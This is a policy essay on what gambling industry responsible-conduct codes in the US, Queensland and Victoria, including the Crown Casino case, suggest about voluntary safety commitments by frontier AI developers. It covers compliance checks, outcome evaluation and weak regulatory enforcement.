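# What gambling's responsible-conduct codes predict about voluntary AI safety commitments

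## What the two kinds of promise are, and how one can inform the other

In responsible gambling codes, casinos, bookmakers and gambling websites promise to limit the harm their products do. The industry has been writing these codes since the 1990s. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, and to hold a model back or add protections if the tests go badly. Companies in both industries are promising to restrain something they earn money from, and they have a large say in how the promises are worded. The gambling codes are more than twenty years older, so researchers, auditors and public inquiries have had time to examine what became of them. That history can help us judge what to expect of the AI promises.

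An answer has to separate three questions: whether a company kept its promise, whether keeping it changed anything, and who was in a position to know. People easily confuse these questions, and a company that can make a good case that it kept its promise has every reason not to correct them.

### What a gambling code contains

Most codes use the same few measures. The most common is information, such as signs, leaflets, helpline numbers and explanations of the odds. Staff intervention means an employee approaches a customer who seems distressed or has been playing for hours. Self-exclusion allows gamblers to ask the company to refuse them entry or close their account. Spending limits, which researchers call pre-commitment, let gamblers decide in advance how much money or time to spend. Advertising rules restrict what companies may claim and whom they may target. These are all forms of harm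 minimisation, which is meant to reduce the damage gambling does without banning it.

The 2015 edition of the American Gaming Association's *Code of Conduct* is a fair example of a gambling code. Members of the association, the main lobby group for US casinos, promise to display a helpline number on casino floors and beside cash machines, explain the odds in general terms where the law allows, train floor staff, and keep advertisements away from audiences that are mostly under age. They also promise "reasonable efforts" to honour written requests from people who want the casino to keep them from gambling. The code sets no spending limits and does not require staff to approach a gambler who appears to be in trouble, though casinos keep the right to exclude people who have not asked to be excluded. Its firmest commitment to intervene is that casinos will make a diligent effort to stop visibly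 intoxicated patrons from gambling.

That clause about drink is an active measure, which requires someone to intervene at the moment of risk. In gambling this means interrupting a customer; for an AI company it could mean delaying a model's release. The helpline sign is a passive measure, which a company fulfils by displaying or publishing something. A sign costs little, and an inspector can quickly confirm that it is on the wall. Interrupting a customer costs the company whatever that customer would have gone on to lose, and it depends on a judgement that outsiders will find hard to check afterwards. Self-exclusion falls between the two, because the gambler starts the process but it works only if staff recognise the person at the door.

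Codes also differ in what happens to a company that ignores them, though they can share the same wording on, for example, staff training. A voluntary code is a set of promises about conduct that an industry or company writes for itself and has no legal duty to keep. The American Gaming Association's code and the British bookmakers' code for high-stake machines are both voluntary. Each member of the American association signs an acknowledgement and reviews its own compliance once a year, and the code provides for no outside checks or penalties. A company also writes its own licence-backed code, but must have one and follow it as a condition of its licence. A statutory rule comes from the law itself, or from a regulator with legal powers, and carries penalties for breach.

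### Where the codes came from

Scholars of the industry have long argued that gambling companies want state regulation because a licence makes a suspect trade respectable. In *Reproducing Responsible Gambling through Codes of Conduct*, Casey (2023) examined why these companies still write rules for themselves, using forty interviews with people involved in online gambling, observation at industry events, and a history of the trade associations.

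The idea of responsible gambling came out of the American industry in the 1980s, and trade associations made it prominent in the 1990s. Casey dates the American Gaming Association to 1995 and describes it as a response to federal scrutiny, particularly the National Gambling Impact Study Commission, and to growing fear that problem gambling could harm the business. Its president, Frank Fahrenkopf, said that "the industry's very existence is at stake" and pointed to tobacco companies as a warning of what happens to an industry that will not admit it has a problem. However, the U.S. Congress' *National Gambling Impact Study Commission Act* (1996) became law in August 1996, after the association was founded, and Associations Now's *How One Leader Helped Build an Association From Nothing* (2013) says the association was founded to fight a proposed 4 per cent federal tax on casinos' gross receipts.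 The association set up a research charity and issued a resource guide in 1996, began a public campaign in 1998 according to The Nevada Independent (2023), and did not publish its code of conduct until 2003, years after the federal pressure began.

It has since revised the code. Associated Press' *Casino Industry In US Has New Rules For Responsible Gambling* (2017) reported a new version, announced within months of two prominent criminal cases that authorities linked to problem gamblers. The two provisions the report highlighted, on explaining the odds and on advertisements that guarantee success, were already in the 2015 edition.

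Online gambling began offshore, in places such as Antigua, Gibraltar and Malta, where regulators required little of operators. In 2003 the body eCOGRA (e-Commerce and Online Gaming Regulation and Assurance) published a code of practice. Its two founding members, which together controlled more than 70 per cent of the online casino market, said openly that players did not trust the sites and that a seal of approval might create the trust that offshore regulators could not.

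In Britain, a trade association called the Interactive Gaming, Gambling and Betting Association (IGGBA) formed in 2001, the year an official review opened the way to a liberalised market. It wrote a code with GamCare, a charity working to prevent gambling harm, and published it in 2003 with the stated hope that government would use it as the basis for future regulation. Government more or less did. In April 2004, a parliamentary committee examining the draft gambling law noted the code and recommended that the new Gambling Commission base its statutory codes on those the industry had already adopted. A rival association formed three months later and published its own code by December. Casey found that the Commission's 2006 licence conditions largely mirrored the trade associations' codes, with the same stress on information, voluntary limits and self-exclusion, and left operators to devise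 their own policies for meeting the conditions.

The industry tried the same thing across Europe. In 2007 the European Gaming and Betting Association, which wanted national gambling monopolies opened to competition, hired eCOGRA to compare its members' standards with those of the state operators. eCOGRA reported that the private companies matched or beat the monopolies in most cases, and the association used this to argue that consumers did not need a monopoly to protect them. The following year the two bodies wrote a joint code with a British association, which makes it hard to call eCOGRA an independent check. After European institutions questioned the credibility of industry codes, the same three groups took their measures through a workshop of the European standards committee in 2010, which made the text look like more than an industry document. They then lobbied with it in Brussels and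 in national capitals, with a message that one regulator summed up to Casey as "if you want to impose rules, use ours."

Casey concludes that trade associations publish codes when governments are deciding how to regulate, in order to influence the decision. People in the industry explain the codes differently. A trade association representative said that its members developed their own standards "because nobody else was doing it", and that this was "just good business", since problem gambling and underage gambling were both bad for the trade. But interviewees also recalled worrying that a jump in problem gambling would bring a ban, or rules so heavy that the business could not work. They were describing a legislative threat, which is a credible prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does not act.

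These accounts are compatible, and probably both true. A trade association can fill a real gap and also hope that its version becomes permanent. Timing alone would not prove Casey's case, because companies might write codes when a market opens simply because they need them then. Better evidence comes from IGGBA's open request that government adopt its code, and from *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2015), a source friendlier to the industry, which says that responsible gambling programmes emerged partly "to deflect government oversight and regulatory activity". This evidence does not settle whether the codes worked, because companies can adopt a good measure for self-interested reasons, and Casey studied the codes' purpose, not how many people they helped.

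### The Reno Model and the quarrel over it

The ideas in the codes owe a good deal to the Reno Model, a framework for designing responsible gambling programmes that the gambling researchers Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer set out in a 2004 paper. Under the model, governments regulate, companies run harm-minimisation programmes and supply accurate information, health services treat people in difficulty, and the gambler, once informed, decides whether and how much to gamble. The model called for measures to be chosen on evidence and for everyone with a stake, including industry, to work together. According to Casey, the American Gaming Association and its Australian counterpart were central to the model's development.

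Most of the argument is about that informed gambler. Issue 6/2017 of the *International Journal of Mental Health and Addiction* contains a long critique by Linda Hancock and Garry Smith, a reply from the Reno model's creators, and a rejoinder. Hancock and Smith objected that the model loads responsibility for harm onto individuals and largely leaves out the machines and venues built to keep people playing. They thought companies embraced it because its precepts, in a line Casey quotes, "do not unduly affect business as usual". Borrowing a scheme from research on tobacco lobbying, they classed voluntary codes as policy substitution, in which an industry offers a mild measure to keep government from imposing a stronger one. Their rejoinder, *Replacing the Reno Model with a Robust Public Health Approach*, proposed instead giving operators a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps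 against harm they can foresee, together with independent regulation and research.

*Gambling Control and Public Health* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski, 2020) argues that critics have misread the Reno model. It quotes the three researchers' 2017 reply, which gives government the final responsibility for protecting consumers and industry the job of minimising harm. It adds that somebody has to make the final decision to gamble, and that making a decision is different from bearing all the responsibility for it. The 2004 text gives this defence some support, since it names companies and governments among those responsible. But a 2011 follow-up paper, by the same three researchers and five others, gives the critics some support too. It holds that once informed, "gamblers assume the burden of gambling responsibly".

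*Gambling Control and Public Health* also argues that if gambling products were addictive in themselves, most users would become addicted. It reports that only about 0.6 per cent have a gambling disorder, and that this rate has stayed roughly level in the United States since the 1970s while gambling expanded enormously. This is a serious argument against the idea that more gambling must produce proportionally more addiction, but a weaker defence of the products. The paper gives 0.6 per cent first as a share of players and then as a share of the whole population, and a count of diagnosed disorder leaves out people whose losses hurt their families but who don't meet the diagnosis. A steady overall rate could also hide a very high rate among regular users of one kind of machine.

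*Extending the RENO Model* thanks six gambling operators and industry bodies, including Camelot in Britain and Loto-Québec in Canada, for supporting the project. The authors disclosed that support and declared that it created no conflict of interest. Much of the thinking behind industry codes therefore came from people whom the industry helped to pay, though that does not make their arguments wrong. *Blame It on Reno* (2017), a commentary that broadly endorses Hancock and Smith's views, still calls their history too selective and questions whether one model caused as much as they say. It also points to more ordinary obstacles to reform, such as how slowly venues replace their machines.

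*Reflections on Responsibility* (Reith, 2008) opens with a dictionary entry that defines "responsible" as either answerable to somebody else or capable of rational conduct. Under the first meaning, a responsible gambling code lists what a company must answer for. Under the second, it lists ways to help customers behave sensibly, and a company that has put up signs and trained its staff has done most of its share. A duty of care would push the company towards active measures.

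### Keeping a promise and changing something

A compliance check tests whether a company did what its code says, while an outcome evaluation tests whether the code changed behaviour or harm. An outcome evaluation is much harder because it requires evidence of what would have happened without the code, such as data from similar venues without one or good records from before it began.

Spending limits show that a company can fully carry out a measure without reducing harm. Shaffer and Ladouceur (2015) warn that when gamblers must commit to a maximum loss, some set it very high and then play up to it. An auditor would find that every customer had a limit and would pass the company, even though the measure might be doing nothing or making some people's losses worse. The Reno researchers conclude that nobody should assume a sensible-sounding programme works, which their critics would have little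 reason to dispute. Casey summarises the research as showing that information, self-exclusion and voluntary limits bring some benefit, but that the evidence is limited and few gamblers know about the tools or use them.

Either test requires access. A researcher can photograph a sign, but to learn whether staff stepped in when they should have, they must see the company's records or watch the gaming floor. When companies review themselves, as American casinos do under their code, the people best able to see failures also have the most to lose from a bad report.

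### From gambling to AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made their promises in two main forms. Some are joint pledges to governments, notably those made by seven companies to the White House in July 2023 and those announced at the Seoul summit in 2024. Others are frontier safety frameworks, in which a single developer publishes a policy that sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The level of ability that triggers extra safeguards is called a capability threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats such efforts as self-regulation, and in the terms used for gambling they began as voluntary codes. On paper they are more ambitious than the casinos' code because they include a strong active measure. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are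 Insufficient*, the Seoul pledges extend to halting development or deployment if a company cannot reduce the risk enough. The same newsletter notes that a company could break its word without serious consequences. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which AI governance measures are feasible, adds that verification cannot rely on voluntary governance alone, because an attestation means little without a trusted third party behind it.

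Most people who look for precedents have looked outside gambling. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares arguments against AI regulation with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also turns to tobacco, where it took lawsuits to reveal what the companies knew. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, looks back to the early internet and social media. Wildeford gives a more hopeful precedent in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recalling that airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices that later formed the basis of federal aviation rules. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether the White House pledges would provide a basis for regulation or obstruct it. IGGBA's code raises the same doubt, since it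 did lead to regulation, but along lines the industry had drawn.

There is no well-known comparison of gambling's codes with AI safety commitments. *Accountability in AI* (2021) covers both gambling and AI, but it is about AI used inside a gambling business. Its authors helped Playtech, a gambling software company, with models meant to identify online customers at risk of harm. Gambling seems worth studying because companies published specific promises and other people then checked whether they had kept them. Tobacco mostly lacks such a record, and its story is largely about companies hiding evidence.

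Findings about bookmakers can suggest what to expect of AI developers, but only by analogy, not as direct evidence. In both industries the company profits from the activity it promises to restrain, drafts much of the promise itself, holds most of the information about whether it complied, and acts while governments are considering rules of their own. If those conditions produced certain results in gambling, similar results in AI become more likely, and the AI cases can then be checked for them. The analogy is weakest on harm. Gambling losses happen every day and can be counted, whereas frontier safety frameworks address catastrophes that nobody wants to observe even once. It may therefore never be possible to evaluate the most important AI promises by their outcomes, as can be done in gambling, which makes compliance checks and the choice of who carries them out more important.

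## Queensland's voluntary code for all gambling venues

The Australian state of Queensland introduced a responsible gambling code in May 2002. More than two decades later, its clubs and hotels, which hold most of the state's gaming machines, still appear to have no general legal duty to follow it. Since then, researchers have inspected venues, the government has reviewed the code three times, and the state auditor has examined the regulator.

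### Who wrote the code and what it contained

Queensland's gambling industry developed its code with community groups and government, whereas the American casinos' trade association wrote its own. According to the Queensland Responsible Gambling Advisory Committee's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Inquiry into Gambling* (2009), gambling companies and community groups began meeting informally with a government department in 1994 and became a formal committee in 1996. The committee spent five years developing the code. From 2000, its community and industry members took turns chairing it, a year at a time.

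The 2004 revised edition of Queensland Treasury's *Queensland Responsible Gambling Code of Practice* lists the committee's members. The industry seats went to a casino, a betting company, the lottery operator and the trade bodies for clubs and hotels. The other members came from counselling services, churches, welfare and ethnic community councils, and three government agencies. A committee for a voluntary code could hardly be much more balanced, so industry authorship alone can't explain what happened later.

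Under the code, venues promised to display the odds of winning major prizes, the risks of gambling and where to get help. They also promised to name a trained person to assist customers with gambling problems, offer self-exclusion, and stop sending promotions to people who had excluded themselves. They would keep out minors, refuse to lend money for gambling, and put cash machines away from gambling areas "where safe and practicable". They would pay large winnings by cheque and wait until the next trading day, or 24 hours, before cashing the cheque on the premises. This last promise comes close to an active measure, since it stops customers from putting a big win straight back into a machine.

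The promise that mattered most for heavy gamblers was much vaguer. Venues were to ensure that customers "are discouraged from participating in extended, intensive and repetitive play". The code did not specify a number of hours or say what staff should do. A manager could hang up a clock and claim to comply, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. No other Australian jurisdiction's code told staff to intervene with customers they were worried about either, according to Hing, Nuske and Holdsworth (2022), who cite a 2010 report by the Productivity Commission, the national government's economic advisory body.

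A venue that ignored the code usually faced no penalty. Some of the code's practices were also legal requirements, and breaking those could lead to action under the relevant Acts. For the rest, instead of penalties, the 2004 edition contained a promise of independent monitoring and regular evaluation of the code, and a warning that government might turn minimum standards into law after a review.

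The Queensland Department of Justice and Attorney-General's *Queensland responsible gambling Code of Practice* (2015) kept the warning but dropped the word "independently" from the promise of monitoring. It also made each industry sector responsible for updating its own part of the compliance manual, which a government office had maintained. The sectors would send their changes to the advisory committee only "for noting".

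### What researchers found in the venues

Helen Breen, Jeremy Buultjens and Nerilee Hing, researchers at Southern Cross University, began studying the code within months of its launch. In *Queensland's responsible gambling code of practice* (2002), they report that managers and staff in a remote part of the state showed real concern for their customers but generally understood the code poorly, except for the parts that were also law. The managers and staff also doubted that most of the code's strategies would have much effect.

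The main study, *The Responsible Gambling Code in Queensland, Australia* (Breen, Buultjens and Hing, 2005), drew on inspections of 30 casinos, hotels and clubs and interviews with 35 managers and staff. It covered Longreach in the outback, the coastal city of Townsville, and the state's southeast. Most venues had implemented between 40 and 60 per cent of the code's practices. An earlier paper from the project, *The responsible gambling code in Queensland* (2003), reports that a few venues had implemented nearly everything and a few hardly anything. Managers mostly rated a venue's physical layout as more effective than passive measures such as information and signs.

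In *Evaluating implementation of a voluntary responsible gambling code in Queensland, Australia* (2005), the same researchers reported implementation of 85 per cent in venues with large gaming installations and 56 per cent in those with small ones. Training, membership of an industry association, good support materials, regular audits and overlap between the code and the law all helped implementation. High staff turnover, managerial apathy, remote locations and the workload of small-business managers hindered it.

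These obstacles suggest that protecting profits is not the only reason venues fail to follow codes. The venues with the most machines complied most, whereas they might be expected to comply least if profit were all that mattered. Large venues have staff to spare for compliance and probably also expect more attention from regulators. Many of the lapses look more like neglect than resistance, although profit may still explain why nobody wrote a stricter code.

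The 40 to 60 per cent range probably overstates compliance with the voluntary part of the code, because venues could earn part of their score by following practices the law already required. The sample was also small, and the researchers visited early, when some managers were still learning what was in the code. Compliance may have improved later. The study checked compliance and did not evaluate outcomes, and the managers' views on which practices worked are opinions.

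A review in the neighbouring Northern Territory gives a better idea of which practices venues skip. Crundall and Boon-Ngork (2005), in *Voluntary Implementation of the Northern Territory Code of Practice for Responsible Gambling*, sent questionnaires about a similar code to 131 gambling outlets, received 97 back and visited 54 of those that replied. They estimated average compliance at 77 per cent. That figure excludes outlets that did not reply and relies heavily on self-reports, so it isn't safe to conclude that the Territory's venues behaved better than Queensland's.

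In both clubs and hotels, Crundall and Boon-Ngork found weaknesses in keeping a register of incidents, working with local support services, and helping self-excluded customers extend their bans to other venues, all of which take effort. They also found inadequate displays about the risks of gambling and missing signs at cash machines. Passive measures like these may be easy to check, but venues can still neglect them if nobody does.

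The four Territory bookmakers who took part complied with 36 per cent of the practices, although nobody had sent them the code or trained them in it. Four bookmakers are too few to set a baseline for Queensland's clubs, but a code shouldn't be credited with every good practice an inspector finds, because some would have been there anyway. Compliance was highest in the casinos, at 93 per cent, and Crundall and Boon-Ngork observed that it was generally higher in the more strictly regulated sectors. This fits the Queensland finding that legal overlap helped, though casinos also tend to be large.

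### What the auditor found in 2024

The government reviewed the code's implementation, then "cultural shift", and then its sustainability. The Queensland Government's *Queensland responsible gambling code of practice report on the sustainability review* (2014) used data from 2006 and 2007. The Queensland Responsible Gambling Advisory Committee records that exclusion legislation began in May 2005, and that in April 2008 the government announced it would legislate for mandatory training for club and hotel staff who provide gaming. The government therefore acted on its threat to legislate, but it did so piece by piece and left the code as a whole voluntary.

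The most thorough account of the results is the Queensland Audit Office's *Minimising gambling harm*, presented to the state parliament in February 2024. By then, only Queensland and Western Australia did not require gambling operators to follow a code, and Western Australia allows gaming machines only in its casino. The auditors found that Queensland's regulator, an office within the Department of Justice and Attorney-General, could not force operators to adopt the code or fine them for breaching it.

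The regulator also could not readily tell how far operators across the state were following the code, some twenty years after Breen and her colleagues inspected 30 venues. Its inspectors visited venues every one to three years with checklists that mostly allowed only yes or no answers. The checklists did not fully match the code, and did not examine in any depth how well a venue identified and helped people at risk. The department's compliance plans concentrated on alcohol, and their gambling coverage was limited to venues with gaming machines, leaving out online betting. The department had not published its annual statistics since December 2020.

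The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department did not know whether its strategies had reduced harm. The department had published a harm minimisation plan in July 2021 without collecting baseline data, and took another 16 months to produce a framework for evaluating it. Its most recent survey of how many people gambled, and how many were at risk, dated from 2016–17. One programme put gambling brochures in doctors' clinics. The department could report that people took about 3,000 of them from 760 clinics in three months, or roughly four per clinic, but not whether anyone gambled less as a result.

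Gambling losses in Queensland rose by 36 per cent between 2018–19 and 2022–23, to A$6.1 billion. Losses are only a rough guide to harm, and nobody knows what they would have been without the code, so the rise doesn't prove that the code failed. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that after two decades the state had no good evidence of whether the code worked, which may be worse for the regulator than proof of failure.

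The department was not a reliable judge of its own work. After an earlier audit, it assessed itself against the auditors' guide to good regulation and reported that its gambling office complied. The auditors disagreed and said the self-assessment "could have been more insightful". Weak legal powers also explain only part of the problem, because the department made limited use of a power it did have. Since May 2020 it had been able to attach harm minimisation conditions when it granted or varied a licence, but by June 2023 it had done so in only 59 of 354 approvals, or about one in six.

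### Why the code is still voluntary

The department began a review in June 2022 with the aim of making the code mandatory. It paused the review to work on other things, but had restarted it by the time of the audit. It expected to finish the review and the changes to the law by September 2024. The auditors urged the department to give the review priority.

In 2024 Queensland passed a law requiring a mandatory code of conduct, but only for casinos. Meacham's *Crackdown on gambling, money laundering as laws pass* reports that the law completed the implementation of recommendations from a 2022 review of the casino company Star Entertainment. An inquiry had shown that Star neglected its duties on money laundering and responsible gambling and deliberately misled the regulator, and the government fined it A$100 million. The Queensland Government (2024) said the law would require casinos to make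 customers use cards for certain games, with compulsory spending limits and enforced breaks. Casinos would also have to follow an enforceable code of conduct, which a later regulation would set out. That code is a statutory rule, but its reach is narrow because casinos hold few of the state's gaming machines. When the 2021 plan came out, the Goulburn Post's *Queensland's gambling code up for review* counted about 3,700 machines in casinos and about 40,000 in clubs and hotels.

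No mandatory code seems to have followed for those clubs and hotels. Labor, which had begun the review, lost office, and the new government launched its own Gambling Harm Action Plan 2026–28 in May 2026. In its launch statement, *Crisafulli Government acts to prevent gambling harm* (2026), the Queensland Government promised more than A$17 million a year for support services and programmes but did not mention the code. The plan's official summary, in the Queensland Government's *Gambling harm minimisation*, is worded as encouragement: "supporting venues to adopt better practice approaches". The Queensland Government's *Responsible gambling code of practice and resource manuals* (2014), a web page it updated in July 2026, still offers the code alongside manuals that industry helped to write.

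Inspections seem to have improved. Under the Queensland Government's *Gaming machine audit program*, inspectors now talk to managers and staff, ask how a venue detects signs of harm and what it does next, and look for evidence that its board discusses gambling harm. This answers some of the auditors' complaints about checklists. But the programme lists the code separately from "existing legislative requirements", which suggests that inspectors may now find breaches more easily but still be no better able to punish them.

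Keeping the code voluntary is defensible. Its most useful parts can become law one at a time, as exclusion and training did, and a small club with an overworked manager may benefit more from advice than from the threat of a fine. But most other Australian states and territories also have small clubs, and they manage with mandatory codes, including the ones Victoria ties to its gambling licences. A mandatory code could also set lighter standards for small venues, as Queensland's voluntary code already does for some kinds of gambling.

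The simplest reason for the delay is that a regulator cannot pass a law. It needs a minister who wants the change and time in parliament. The casino bill had a much stronger claim on both because it followed a scandal and a list of recommendations, while clubs and hotels had had no scandal on that scale. A voluntary code also has no expiry date, so the old arrangement continued whenever the review slipped, and venues lost nothing by the delay.

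Money and politics probably made the delay easier to tolerate, though the auditors did not say that either had caused it. The state collected A$1.9 billion in gambling taxes and levies in 2022–23, about half of it from gaming machines in clubs and hotels, and only 0.62 per cent of the total went back to the department for reducing harm. The new government has presented itself as a supporter of these venues. The Queensland Government's *Big win for smaller community clubs in Queensland* (2025) called smaller clubs "often the backbone" of their communities and announced that clubs with several venues could hold more machines, within the existing statewide cap. The Queensland Government's *Crisafulli Government delivers reforms for hospitality industry* promised hotels and clubs less red tape, whereas a mandatory code would add to it.

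It is less clear that the industry blocked the change from inside the advisory committee. The Queensland Audit Office warned that operators who profit from gambling had a conflict of interest when they led work on reducing harm. But it found that the committee met only three times in 2022–23 and received little more than progress updates, so a decisive dispute there seems unlikely. The lack of evidence may have protected the code more than lobbying did. A minister who wanted to replace the code would have needed to show that venues were breaking their promises or that gamblers were suffering as a result, and the regulator had not collected the data to show either.

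## Victoria's licence-backed codes and Crown Casino

Under a 2007 law, Victorian venues with gaming machines had to have a responsible gambling code as a condition of their licences. The companies still wrote the codes themselves, but Victoria's gambling regulator, unlike Queensland's, could fine a venue that repeatedly broke its code, or suspend or cancel its licence. Even so, Crown Melbourne, which runs the state's only casino, breached its code for about twelve years before anyone punished it. Victoria's codes should have worked much better than Queensland's if the lack of penalties was the main problem there.

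### How the codes gained legal force

The system grew out of a 2006 government report on problem gambling, according to *Responsible service of gambling*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, the public inquiry into Crown. At first the regulator had to approve the text of Crown's code. Since a 2017 amendment, the code has had to comply with a ministerial direction that lists what it must contain. Most of the measures required of Crown were passive, such as giving customers information. The main active measure was a process for interacting with customers who showed signs of distress that might come from problem gambling. The direction let Crown decide what that process would be and how soon it would start.

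A venue could also gain from having a code, whether or not anyone checked that its staff followed it. *Responsible gambling codes of conduct* (Rintoul, Deblaquiere and Thomas, 2017) reports that the regulator gave codes considerable weight when clubs and hotels applied for new or additional licences, and that venues cited their codes at hearings as proof of competence. Crown argued for years that it could be relied on to run some machines under looser rules than pubs had.

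### What researchers saw in pubs and clubs

Over a year from February 2015, Rintoul and her colleagues made unannounced visits to all 11 clubs and hotels with gaming machines in two Melbourne neighbourhoods. They visited each venue two to five times, for 45 minutes on average, and sometimes played the machines so as not to stand out. They compared what they saw with the venues' eight codes (some venues shared one), using a checklist of behaviours that earlier research had linked to gambling problems. They also spoke to 40 local gamblers, selected for past or current gambling problems, and to 20 professionals, including counsellors, venue staff and people who worked in regulation.

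The venues generally had their signs and leaflets in place. In 34 hours of observation, the researchers almost always saw behaviour that indicated probable gambling problems, such as people withdrawing cash repeatedly or playing two machines at once. They never saw an employee suggest that someone slow down or take a break. Of the 36 gamblers they asked, 32 said staff had never approached them about their gambling. The other four remembered fairly minor efforts. One recalled that an employee had told her to go home on a single night in many years of gambling.

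Staff had many chances to step in, because they were regularly on the floor fixing machines and bringing people food and drinks, often for free. Some encouraged more gambling. When one researcher asked to cash out an A$60 win, an attendant told her the venue only gave paper dockets for more than A$200, and suggested she keep playing in case she won again. When a payment terminal rejected a researcher's card, an employee suggested trying a smaller amount. One venue worker said a manager had hinted that anyone who told gamblers to stop would lose their job.

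The rules on cash gave staff an especially good opportunity to intervene. Victoria had removed cash machines from venues in 2012, but customers could still withdraw money at the counter, up to A$200 at a time with no daily limit. Supporters argued that having to ask an employee for money would deter people, and that the employee could step in. One gambler told Rintoul and colleagues about spending A$1,000 in a session this way, and a venue professional described customers coming back eight, nine or ten times.

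The study covered only two districts, mostly on weekdays between 9 am and 8 pm and never at closing time. The researchers could not watch any one gambler for long without attracting attention. They spent about three hours in each venue, so staff may well have helped people when the researchers were not watching. Nine of the 11 venues refused to take part or did not reply, so the study had little evidence from management. But the interviews covered years of gambling and agreed with the observations, and the interviewees were the kind of customers the codes told staff to approach.

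Not all of them wanted to be approached. One said it would be embarrassing, and several were surprised that anyone expected it of staff. In slides for a June 2017 webinar, Rintoul and colleagues asked whether such interventions would work. Their study could not show this, because it was a compliance check. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect staff to interrupt some sessions, and preferred measures that did not depend on an awkward conversation, such as binding loss limits and a ban on serving food and drink at the machines.

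To the researchers' knowledge, the regulator had no formal system for checking whether staff stepped in. Venues reported on their own compliance each year, and in 2015–16 the regulator reported issuing no formal warnings to any of the state's more than 500 machine operators. The lack of warnings is very weak evidence of how the venues behaved. Making a breach an offence might not have helped either. The Australian Capital Territory had done so, but Laurie Brown, a professor who spoke at the same webinar, said its regulator audited clubs against the letter of the law and needed to police what they did in practice.

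### What Crown promised and what it did

Crown's casino is open around the clock, is allowed to operate 2,628 gaming machines, and had roughly 12,000 to 14,000 gamblers a day at the time of the royal commission. In its first code, adopted in 2009, Crown promised that staff would approach customers who showed signs of distress and offer help, such as a cup of tea somewhere quieter or encouragement to take a break. The code listed "gambling for extended periods without a break" as one of the signs, without specifying a number of hours. Crown later reworded this as "often gambles for long periods without a break".

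Crown's internal Play Periods Policy set times for staff to check on customers. Under a trial version from 2012, staff would first observe a customer after 12 hours of play and speak to them after 16. After 24 hours, they might ask the customer to leave. Crown changed the policy several times, but until the royal commission began, no version called for a check before 12 hours. From December 2019, the policy covered only members of Crown's loyalty programme, and staff could meet the 12-hour requirement by watching from a distance.

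Crown's code cited three studies as the source of its warning signs, and two of them included three hours without a proper break. The royal commission therefore read "long" as at least three hours, with an outer limit of five to six. Crown argued that the Play Periods Policy defined the phrase, but the commission found no merit in this because the code did not refer to the policy. The code of another Victorian operator, ALH Group, set the figure at three hours. The dispute shows how a company can gain by privately defining the terms of a public promise.

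Crown did not keep to its own policy either. Staff logged long sessions in a register, and the royal commission reproduced the entries for an arbitrarily chosen day, 10 June 2019. Eighteen entries concerned customers who had been playing for 18 hours or more, some for over 24. Under the policy, staff should have spoken to each of them at 12, 16 and 20 hours. The register for a day in March 2021, after the state had announced the inquiry, had similar entries.

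Sonja Bauer, then head of responsible gaming at Crown's parent company, said that the alerts behind these entries measured only the time between a customer's first and latest use of a loyalty card. By her account, someone could play for five minutes, go to the football and trigger an alert by playing again 17 hours later. The commission rejected this after Crown's marketing chief explained that the company could track how long members spent at a machine or table. Four of the 18 entries allow for breaks of several hours, which gives Bauer's claim slight support, but eleven record no significant break.

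Evidence from gamblers and counsellors matched the register. A former teacher, whom the commission called Elizabeth, said she once played for about 52 hours and recognised staff returning for new shifts. Nobody asked if she was all right, though one staff member asked if she was still there. Counsellors said that staff mostly stepped in when customers fell asleep or misbehaved.

The casino never had enough staff to keep its promise. It employed seven responsible gaming advisers until 2018 and 12 after that, with no more than three on duty at once. When all three were working, each had to supervise about 870 machines and 180 tables. Crown expected other employees to help, but their induction training spent ten minutes on "observable signs", and several employees whom the commission selected at random did not know the term. In 2019 staff logged about nine interactions a day over possible problem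 gambling, while the commission's lower estimate was that more than 130 problem gamblers might be in the casino on an average day. The commission called the advisers' task impossible and did not blame them for the lapses it found in the register.

Keeping the promise would also have been expensive. The royal commission cited an estimate that problem gamblers accounted for 58.7 per cent of spending on the casino's table games. Peter Lawrence, who ran customer service for high rollers, agreed under questioning that he and his colleagues put money ahead of customers' welfare. A former host, whose job was to look after regular gamblers, said managers told hosts to steer customers away from self-exclusion. In Queensland, venues with large gaming installations had complied best, apparently because they had staff to spare. Crown had more staff than any pub but chose not to use them to keep its promise.

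### Why the regulator's reviews let it pass

The regulator knew about much of this. It reviewed the casino roughly every five years. In 2008 it was already encouraging Crown to use its loyalty-member data to find people at risk, and it formally recommended this in the next review. In June 2018 it described Crown's practice of stepping in only after 16 or 24 hours as "very conservative, and not conducive to responsible lengths of play". It pointed to a casino in Auckland where staff received an alert after five hours.

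But the regulator treated the long sessions as something Crown could improve rather than as a breach. According to Crown, the same 2018 review found that the casino had generally complied with its code in each of the previous five years. The regulator later accepted that Crown had satisfactorily carried out all the responsible gambling recommendations that had fallen due. The reviewers had Crown's intervention times but, unlike the royal commission, they do not seem to have asked what "long" meant in the code and compared the answer with a day's entries in the register.

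The regulator could have acted against Crown's licence if it had found repeated breaches, but the fines it could impose were tiny for a company of that size. *Crown Melbourne fined $1 million*, a notice from the regulator (now the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission), concerns an earlier penalty for failing to vet the junket operators who brought in high-spending gamblers. It was the first time Crown had received the maximum fine, then A$1 million. Gamblers spent about A$1.8 billion at the casino in the 2018 financial year, so the maximum fine was equal to roughly five hours of that spending.

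Outside experts did not expose the problem either. In 2019 Crown's parent company set up a panel of three academics, including Alex Blaszczynski, co-creator of the Reno Model. Their August 2020 report made 17 recommendations and noted that little was known about whether Crown's measures worked, because outsiders could not readily get its data. VGCCC's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2022) found no evidence that Crown had pointed the panel to the regulator's criticism of its intervention times. The VGCCC called the panel's task superficial and suspected Crown of using the panel as a distraction. That may be too harsh, since the panel had a copy of the 2018 review and could have found the criticism itself, and the royal commission commended Crown for setting the panel up.

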